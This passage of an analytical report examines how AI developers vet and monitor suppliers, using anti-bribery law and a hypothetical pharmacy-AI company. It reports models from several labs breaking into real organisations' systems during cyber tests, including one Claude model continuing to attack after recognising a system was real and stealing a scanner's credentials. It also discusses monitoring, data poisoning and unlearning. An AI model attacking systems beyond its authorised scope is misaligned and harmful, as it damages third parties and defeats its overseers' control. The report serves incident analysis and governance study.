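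Irregular then warned other customers. It told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website in the same way (OpenAI, 2026). Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular said all four developers' cases came from the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

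Constantin concludes that the affair is more about managing suppliers than about four laboratories losing control of their models. That is mostly right, because one configuration error exposed all of them. But the models' behaviour also mattered. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but kept attacking. The newest of Anthropic's three models stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

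Anthropic's review helped three other developers that shared its supplier, but the warning may not have reached everyone who needed it. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether the error had affected any other clients. When one customer of a shared supplier has an incident, the others should recheck the supplier and ask it directly whether they have the same problem.

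If someone had asked Irregular in June whether its machines were offline, it would have given an honest but false answer. Trying to open a web page from one of the machines would have taken seconds and almost certainly revealed the error. Anthropic also lists measures that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs in real time.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute that same summer suggests that monitoring can catch problems much sooner. On 25 July the institute started a test in which it deliberately allowed internet access, and some of the models went beyond the systems they had permission to use. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Detection took three days, compared with roughly three months for the earliest incident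 at Irregular. The two cases differ in other ways, and a model can still do a lot of damage in three days.

### What checking costs

A thorough review takes twelve hours per supplier, so reviewing 40 suppliers once a year takes 480 hours. Reviewing them every month would take 5,760 hours a year, the work of more than three full-time employees. Most companies will therefore review only a few critical suppliers monthly and rely on software for the rest.

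Automated checks also create work for staff. If a program checks 40 suppliers every day and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks, it will produce about 146 false alarms a year, compared with an average of two real cases. Investigating the false alarms at two hours each would take almost 300 hours. A more serious problem is that staff who have dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss a real one. Tarn could require two separate signs of a fault before anyone investigates, but it would then be more likely to miss a fault that produces only one.

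Monitors also need access to whatever they watch, and an attacker who takes over a monitor gets that access too. Attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner meant to find security problems. One of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner, then used them to get further into the company's systems.

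Tarn should therefore vet its monitoring tools as suppliers and give them as little access as possible. A program that compares hashes needs to read Quill's files but not change them, and it doesn't need the key to Lathe's servers. Some checks need no access at all. For example, Tarn can measure Basalt's response times without installing anything on Basalt's machines.

### When a supplier fails

It is hard for staff to agree on who is in charge when they have just discovered a break-in. Portland State University's *Incident Response*, a set of course notes, lists questions to settle in advance, including who decides to take a system offline, whom the company has to notify and by when, and what counts as "a clean bill of health" before it declares the system recovered. Tarn could answer all of these questions on one page for each supplier.

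#### Suspend the work

Suspending a supplier limits the damage while the facts are unclear. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review, after finding suspicious records but before confirming any of the three incidents. If the alarm had been false, it would have lost a few days of testing. If Tarn suspects Quill's latest delivery, it can likewise stop feeding the data to Lathe and keep using the last approved version of the assistant.

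It helps to decide at the same time what would end the suspension. After its own incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they ran, and a rethink of how it designed them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). About two months later it resumed most of its testing. Company A's officers had no such conditions and gave in to pressure from sales.

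#### Revoke the keys

The customer should also cancel every password and key that the supplier holds or could have exposed, because a stolen key works until somebody cancels it. Keys are often the thieves' main target. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been collecting access keys for LLMjacking, the crime to which Fireworks linked its own breaches.

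Cancelling keys can interrupt the service, so staff may wait until they are certain. Tarn can make the decision easier by giving each supplier its own key. Cancelling Lathe's key would then stop the fine-tuning, but pharmacists could still use the assistant.

#### Investigate and notify

A supplier's own account is a useful start, but the customer should also ask for the evidence, such as the stolen files, the access logs or the records of what a model did. Because the customer has its own reasons to play down a problem, it may also need an outside reviewer. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the test records.

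The people affected may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic tried to contact three organisations that Claude had broken into, and the two it reached had not noticed. Telling the public is a separate decision. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). If Anthropic and OpenAI had taken the same view, other laboratories would have had much less reason to check their own tests.

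#### Replace the supplier or keep it

OpenAI has dropped one supplier after an incident and kept another. Mixpanel provided software that showed OpenAI how people used the website for its programming interface, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied a dataset about its customers' users. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave it the affected data on 25 November.

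The next day OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The dataset included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no chats, passwords or keys, so OpenAI did not tell users to change their passwords or keys. It removed Mixpanel from its services, ended the relationship and began notifying users. It also started wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its requirements for all of them. In December it clarified that the incident had also affected some ChatGPT users.

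Reviewing the other vendors was sensible, because a supplier's failure is evidence about the process that approved it. Dropping Mixpanel prevented future leaks, but it could not recover the leaked email addresses, which criminals can use to send convincing messages that pretend to be from OpenAI. OpenAI could only have reduced that risk before the leak, by asking whether a tool for counting clicks needed people's names.

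OpenAI treated Irregular differently, saying it would continue the partnership and review its rules for outside testing. Irregular paused its tests and added safeguards. Irregular was probably much harder to replace, just as a large developer cannot easily leave its compute supplier. The harm does not explain the difference, since breaking into a stranger's website is arguably worse than losing a list of email addresses. Customers can also respond differently to the same supplier's failure, as when Meta left Mercor after its breach while OpenAI kept its projects going.

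### What stays in the weights

Once a company dismisses a corrupt agent, the agent can no longer use the company's money, though the old bribes remain a legal problem. If Tarn dismisses Quill, however, any wrong doses the assistant has already learned stay in its weights.

#### Training again

The most reliable remedy is to go back to weights from before the bad data and train again without it. For Tarn this takes fairly little computing power. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. Suppose developers trained Tarn's base model on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A year of Quill's answers, at 300 tokens each and with three passes through the data, comes to about 43 million tokens. Repeating the fine-tuning would therefore take about 1/350,000 of the compute used to train the base model.

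Most of Tarn's cost would come from finding the bad answers, which would take longer the longer the fault went unnoticed. After 18 months, Tarn would have 72,000 suspect answers, and a pharmacist who spent two minutes on each would need 2,400 hours. After a month and a half, it would have about 6,000, which would take 200 hours. Tarn could instead discard all the data from that period, but it would lose the good answers too.

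*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining does not help if some poisoned examples remain unidentified in the data, because they put the backdoor into the new model. Tarn should therefore discard a suspicious delivery completely if it cannot establish which answers an intruder altered.

Bad data is much harder to remove when a leading developer finds it in the original training of a large model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining from scratch "computationally infeasible" when the data to remove is a tiny part of the whole. Saved copies of the model can reduce the amount of retraining, but only if the developer kept one from before the model was trained on the bad data.

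#### Unlearning

Researchers have therefore looked for "machine unlearning" methods, which aim to remove the effect of particular data without retraining the model. If a method works, the model should behave as if it had never seen the data. Hu and colleagues tested five methods. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise the details. They then used each method to try to make the model forget some of them.

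When the researchers asked one of the treated models for a postcode, it typically produced nonsense. A language model scores every possible next piece of text and normally picks one with a high score. The researchers instead looked only at letters and digits and picked the one with the lowest score each time, which recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that the model had supposedly forgotten. The unlearning had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the ranking, so anyone who knew to look there could still find them.

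The 97% is the highest figure, and reading the scores requires more access than an ordinary user has. It is still a bad result for a developer that has to assure a regulator that someone's personal data is gone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which examines how forgotten material returns when developers train a model further, also notes that studies keep finding these methods fragile.

The evidence on poisoned data is more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tried several unlearning methods on image-recognition models and found that their success varied widely with the type of attack and how the attacker carried it out. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for cases where the developer has found only some of the poisoned data. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

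Tarn may not need true unlearning to correct a wrong dose. Its assistant only has to give the right answer, and further training on correct doses may achieve that, as long as Tarn tests the result thoroughly. But if Quill's answers contained patients' names, or Quill had no right to sell the answers, teaching the assistant not to repeat them would not fix the underlying problem.

#### Orders to delete models

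Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models along with the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, first did so in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

In January 2021 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, a photo-app company. It alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this, but had 90 days to destroy any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained photos. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, one FTC commissioner called this a "course correction" because the company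 could not keep what it had gained from its alleged conduct. Such an order is severe because the words "in part" mean a company can have to destroy a whole model over a small share of bad data.

Both companies had to answer for their own conduct. The case of Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, is closer to a supplier problem. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai about three million users' photos, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026 without a financial penalty. The order bars them from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

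The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. But The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in April, almost twelve years after receiving the photos, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted them and said it had also deleted the models trained on them.

Basic due diligence might have exposed the problem in 2014. OkCupid's founders had allegedly invested in Clarifai, which received the photos without paying for them and without any agreement on their use, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). Asking for the business reason behind the deal, as anti-bribery checks do, would have led to the question of whether OkCupid's users had agreed to the transfer. A developer that discovers such a problem years later also needs a record of which datasets went into which models to know what to delete.

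## Who makes companies keep checking their suppliers?

Tarn's yearly reviews, planted keys and phone calls to pharmacists all cost money, and in most years they will find nothing serious. Companies are more likely to keep paying for such checks when an outsider can penalize them for stopping. For anti-bribery checks, that outsider has mainly been DOJ, which has resolved far fewer corporate cases since early 2025.

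### What the FCPA offers a company that checks

Under the FCPA, a company can face large penalties for bribes that someone else paid. In July 2026 the agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it had customs brokers bribe Mexican border officials to accept contaminated shipments, according to Law360's *Scoular Agrees To $10M Deal Resolving Mexico Bribe Case*. *Anti-Corruption Enforcement and Compliance* (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026) reports that DOJ said some of the bribe money had benefited people connected to cartels, but accepted that Scoular did not know this.

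DOJ combines this threat with leniency. In March 2026 it extended the Criminal Division's policy on self-reporting to nearly all its criminal cases, according to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) sets out three levels of treatment:

| What the company does | What it can expect |
|---|---|
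| Reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the cause, with no aggravating circumstances | No charges, but it gives up its profits from the crime and compensates victims |
| Cooperates and fixes the cause, but reports too late or has aggravating circumstances | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, no outside monitor, and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the guideline range |
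| Does not report itself, but cooperates or fixes the problem to some degree | Credit at the prosecutors' discretion, depending partly on how well its compliance programme works |

The first company to benefit was Balt, a French maker of medical devices. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026), Balt paid a doctor at a French state hospital $602,000 in bribes from about 2017 to 2023, through a Belgian consulting company that sent fake invoices. After receiving anonymous allegations, Balt investigated and reported itself. DOJ declined to prosecute the company, made it give up its $1.2 million profit, and charged a former executive and the consultant.

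Balt's checks on its consultant evidently did not stop six years of false invoices, but Balt avoided charges because it acted on a tip. Vetting earns leniency in much the same way, by helping a company find a bribe early enough to report it. Covington notes that the policy also expects companies to make third-party agents available for interviews. This is easier if the agent's contract includes a duty to cooperate.

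A company that reports a problem may still lack the power to stop it. The telecoms company Millicom owned 55% of its Guatemalan business but did not control its operations, and its partner allegedly blocked its compliance efforts. Millicom reported suspicious payments in 2015, but monthly cash bribes to members of Guatemala's Congress continued for almost three more years. DOJ closed the case in 2018 and reopened it in 2020 after finding evidence of drug money. The Guatemalan business paid $118 million, including a fine that DOJ had halved, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026).

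Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision* points out that this leniency is at DOJ's discretion, while a company that reports itself gives up the chance that nobody would have found out. The chance of going undetected has probably grown.

### Fewer cases since 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered DOJ not to start new FCPA cases for 180 days unless the Attorney General allowed an exception, and to review existing cases. Trump told reporters that the law "sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster", according to IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. He argued in the order that prosecutors had stretched the Act to punish routine business practices abroad, and that this hurt American companies and therefore national security.

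The U.S. Department of Justice ended the pause in June with its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). The guidelines direct prosecutors to consider whether a bribe involved cartels, harmed an identifiable American company or threatened national security. Prosecutors are also to concentrate on serious misconduct, such as large, well-hidden bribes, and a senior official must approve each new investigation. The department defends the focus on American victims by noting that foreign companies have committed the most blatant bribery and paid the largest penalties.

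Critics see much wider damage. In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) argues that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of some sanctions have weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption. In *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, Carrier and Carothers (2026) argue that the administration is erasing the gains of earlier presidencies, although some sources of resilience remain. The administration is right that a company forbidden to bribe can lose contracts to rivals that bribe. But weaker enforcement also hurts honest American companies when the rival that bribes is American, and it takes away a good excuse their employees could give for refusing an official's demand.

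DOJ's FCPA unit shrank from 32 prosecutors to 22 while two other fraud units grew, according to *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section Year in Review*. Goudsward, Lynch and Prentice, citing two sources, reported a drop to about 15 during 2025, so the two counts may be from different dates. Mintz (2026) counts three corporate resolutions in 2025, down from nine in 2024. Miller & Chevalier counts two for 2025, Liberty Mutual and Millicom's subsidiary.

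Prosecutors have continued to bring cases against individuals. In October 2026 Charles Finkel, a former executive in the security-printing business, pleaded guilty over more than $14 million in bribes to a Brazilian tax official. Finkel's consulting company sent the money in more than 70 payments to a company owned by the official's wife, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). In November DOJ brought its first case under the law against officials who demand bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases may draw attention to the companies that dealt with those officials.

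However, DOJ has abandoned some very large cases. In May 2026 it moved to drop charges against businessmen linked to India's Adani Group over an alleged $250 million in bribes. According to Arnold & Porter, DOJ told the court that the alleged conduct had not affected American companies, involved criminal organisations or threatened national security, and "was not egregious". A company whose agent bribes an official in a market without American competitors can reasonably conclude that its risk has fallen.

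The SEC has cut back FCPA enforcement even further. It brought no new FCPA cases in 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier, and had brought none in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter. Segall and colleagues list two SEC actions under the Act's accounting provisions in 2026, but neither involved bribery. They also report that Margaret Ryan, then the SEC's enforcement director, said in February that bookkeeping violations without fraud should generally not lead to enforcement cases. This weakens the incentive to vet third parties in particular, because carelessness alone can violate only the accounting provisions.

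A rough calculation shows how much the incentive may have shrunk. Suppose a bribery case would cost a company $50 million, the chance of one in any year is 2%, and good vetting halves that chance. Vetting is then worth $500,000 a year in avoided penalties. If the chance falls by two-thirds, in line with Mintz's count of corporate resolutions, the same vetting is worth about $167,000.

That overstates the fall for a company that plans beyond one presidency. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a bribe paid in December 2026 could lead to a case in 2031, under a different administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren has introduced a bill to extend the limit to ten years. Other countries also prosecute, as France did with Balt. Aganga-Williams (2026) sees no sign that the federal retreat from financial crime is slowing, but Segall and colleagues think reports of the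 FCPA's demise are exaggerated.

### Stronger rules in Britain and in banking

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 puts more of the burden on the company. Under section 7, a commercial organisation commits an offence if a person "associated" with it pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone in management knew. The company's only defence is to prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, such as an agent or a subsidiary. A supplier that only sells it goods usually does not count.

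The Act doesn't define adequate procedures. Government guidance from 2011 gives six principles, including due diligence on associated persons and "monitoring and review". A company that checked its agents only once would struggle to show the latter. The defence can fail even for a small, cooperative company. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees, although it had reported itself and handed over its documents. In the United States, such cooperation might well have prevented charges.

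British enforcement is slow too. According to Arnold & Porter, Ultra Electronics agreed in May 2026 to pay about £15 million for failing to prevent bribery in Algeria and Oman, after an investigation of roughly eight years. It was the Serious Fraud Office's first such agreement since 2022. Parliament has nevertheless created a similar offence, modelled on this one, for large organisations that fail to prevent fraud. It has been in force since September 2025.

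Bank regulators can act before a crime occurs. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on how banks should manage their relationships with third parties. It divides each relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. It says monitoring can be periodic or continuous, and should be more thorough for suppliers that support riskier activities. The guidance is not legally binding, but examiners visit banks regularly and can criticise those that manage their suppliers badly.

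The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required many of these practices of banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must investigate a technology supplier before signing, keep a register of its technology contracts, and decide in advance how often to audit suppliers, based on risk. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm must also have a plan for leaving the supplier, and the contract must let it monitor the supplier continuously and inspect its premises and records.

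A single bank has little power over a giant cloud company, so DORA also lets European authorities designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Basalt were on that list, Tarn would benefit from inspections that it could not have negotiated itself.

| Rule | Does it require later checks? | Consequence of skipping them when nothing has gone wrong |
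|---|---|---|
| FCPA | No, but prosecutors ask about them after a bribe | None under the bribery ban |
| UK Bribery Act | No, but a company without them may lose its only defence | None |
| US bank guidance | It recommends them | Examiners may criticise the bank and demand changes |
| DORA | Yes | Regulators can penalise the firm |

### AI laws and standards

No major AI law imposes a duty as specific as DORA's. Most regulate the developer or its model, and affect suppliers only through general duties on data quality, security or documentation.

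#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's most direct rule on suppliers is Article 25(4), which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The system's provider must have a written agreement with any company that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

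Lathe's training service would fit this description. Quill's position is less clear, because the article does not mention data. But Article 10 requires the provider to examine where its training data came from and how people labelled it, and to make the data as free of errors as possible for its purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate measures against poisoned data and tampered models.

These duties continue after the system goes on sale, since the provider must monitor its performance throughout its life. If the assistant began to recommend wrong doses, the provider would have to investigate. But the Act sets no schedule for checking the supplier itself, and monitoring performance would not reveal that a competitor had bought Quill or that an intruder was copying prompts at Basalt.

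An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Tarn's assistant could fall into the later group if regulators treated it as a medical device.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must give documentation to companies that build on these models. This could help Tarn, but most free, open-source models are exempt. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks. That duty would cover rented data centres, although the Act does not specify how developers should check the centres' owners.

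European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A year of Tarn's fine-tuning uses about 1/350,000 of that power, so Tarn would have to do roughly 117,000 times as much to reach the threshold. Tarn would still be responsible for the assistant as an AI system, because it sells the assistant under its own name.

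A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Its documentation form covers where training data came from, including data obtained from third parties. For the most powerful models, the security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. A March 2025 draft also included reasonable efforts by developers to find out whether others had respected copyright holders' objections when collecting datasets, but the final code dropped this measure.

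#### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights from theft or modification, including by outsiders. A developer would find it hard to describe that protection honestly without considering its compute suppliers, but the law does not require it to vet them. The law also has no specific rule on data vendors.

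The framework can create duties of its own, because a large developer that breaks it risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised to inspect its compute suppliers every year, California could enforce that promise, so developers have a reason to promise little.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California on what the framework must contain. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A developer could miss the shorter deadline if a supplier was slow to tell it about the incident, as Fireworks was with some customers.

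Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires regular outside scrutiny. But the audits examine the developer, so auditors will probably look at its data vendors and compute suppliers only where those suppliers affect the developer's own commitments.

#### Voluntary commitments and standards

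The White House's accord with leading AI companies, signed in September 2026, also relies on outside auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and cover the companies' own controls. Their value will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors, as the experiment in Gujarat showed.

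The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has the clearest wording on later checks. Under "Manage 3", it calls for organisations to monitor third-party resources regularly and document the controls they apply. It also recommends monitoring any pre-trained model they build on. For third-party software and data, the framework recommends policies to address risks, and it recommends contingency plans for when a high-risk supplier fails.

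NIST cannot punish anyone for ignoring this. But under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI or a comparable one. The FCPA gives companies a similar incentive.

### Export controls make suppliers check customers

American law is more demanding about suppliers' checks on their customers. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, especially to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published red flags for chip sellers to watch for. These include a customer that nobody had heard of before the restrictions began in October 2022, and a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

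The bureau also warned cloud companies that they may need a licence to let certain foreign customers train AI models, if the companies know that the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Much like the FCPA, the bureau counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Basalt might therefore ask who owns Tarn and what it plans to train. Tarn has no comparable legal duty to check Basalt's ownership.

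DOJ's leniency policy covers these violations too. In October 2026 Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $976,000 over sales of networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The company missed the most lenient treatment because it reported the sales only when press coverage was imminent. A compute supplier thus has a reason to keep watching its customers and to quickly report what it finds.

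### Who pays for a supplier's mistake?

The FCPA model can still have force in AI, even though developers generally face no comparable criminal liability for what their suppliers do. If Quill's freelancers use chatbots or an intruder breaks into Basalt, no prosecutor will charge Tarn with failing to prevent it, but other kinds of law can make Tarn pay.

#### Contracts and lawsuits

Tarn could sue Quill for delivering machine-written answers that it sold as pharmacists' work. Such a claim pressures Quill to behave, but it gives Tarn little reason to check, and standard contracts often limit what the customer can recover. If Tarn pays Basalt $200,000 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, Tarn would bear $2.8 million of a $3 million loss.

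Tarn's contracts with its customers matter more. If Tarn promised hospitals that pharmacists wrote the training data and this turned out to be false, the hospitals could sue Tarn even if it was not at fault. Large customers can also demand evidence of supplier checks before they buy, which may get a forty-person company to check its suppliers sooner than any AI law would.

The lawsuits over the Mercor breach show which companies this pressure affects. The experts whose data the intruder took had dealt with Mercor, so it was the obvious company to sue. The AI developers that bought its services are harder to hold responsible for its security, but they could still lose the right to use some of the data, or lose a supplier if the cost of the cases left Mercor unable to deliver.

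A developer can be directly liable for copyright infringement even if it didn't know it was infringing. If Quill copied answers from a textbook and Tarn copied them again for training, the publisher could sue Tarn even if Quill had lied about where they came from. Tarn might argue that training was fair use, but it would have to pay lawyers to defend the case.

#### Privacy law

Some privacy rules come close to imposing the liability that is missing, according to the objection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital that decides how to use patients' data may hire Tarn to process it, and Tarn may pass some of the work to Basalt. If Basalt breaks its data-protection duties, Tarn remains "fully liable" to the hospital. The hospital may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and European data-protection authorities interpret this as a continuing duty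 to check those guarantees at appropriate intervals.

California, like DOJ, gives companies a reason to use their audit rights. A business can avoid liability for a service provider's privacy violation if it had no reason to expect one when it shared the data. But under the state's regulations, it may lose this defence if it never enforces its contract or uses its right to audit or test the provider.

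American health-privacy law is weaker on this point. Under HIPAA, Tarn would have to act if it knew that Basalt was repeatedly breaking its promises about patient data. But the Department of Health and Human Services has advised that the rules do not require hospitals to actively monitor their contractors. As with the FCPA's bribery ban, a company that never looks for problems may avoid a duty it would have if it found one.

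#### Defective products

Europe will soon make developers liable for defects even if they didn't know about them and weren't careless. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer must compensate them, even if the fault began in a component from another company. The maker of the component can be liable too.

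If Lathe's fine-tuning caused Tarn's assistant to recommend a fatal dose, the patient's family could therefore claim against Tarn without proving that Tarn was negligent. They would still have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the death, which may be hard when a pharmacist made the final decision. Careful checks on Lathe would not normally give Tarn a defence, unlike adequate procedures under the Bribery Act, so they would help Tarn only by preventing the injury.

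#### The developer's own interest

A developer also has a motive to check its suppliers that a bribing company lacks, because a supplier's faults can hurt the developer even without a prosecution. A successful bribe wins business for the company, at least until someone discovers it, whereas wrong doses make Tarn's assistant worse as soon as it learns them. A leading developer also loses a valuable asset if a compute supplier lets someone copy its weights.

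But self-interest gives a company less reason to check its suppliers when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a leak of pharmacists' questions would cost Tarn $1 million and cost hospitals and patients $9 million, and a $200,000 check would reduce the chance of a leak by ten percentage points. The check would prevent $1 million in losses on average, but only $100,000 of that would be Tarn's, so Tarn would lose money by paying for it. If the hospitals and patients could recover their losses from Tarn, the check would save Tarn $1 million on average, five times what it cost.
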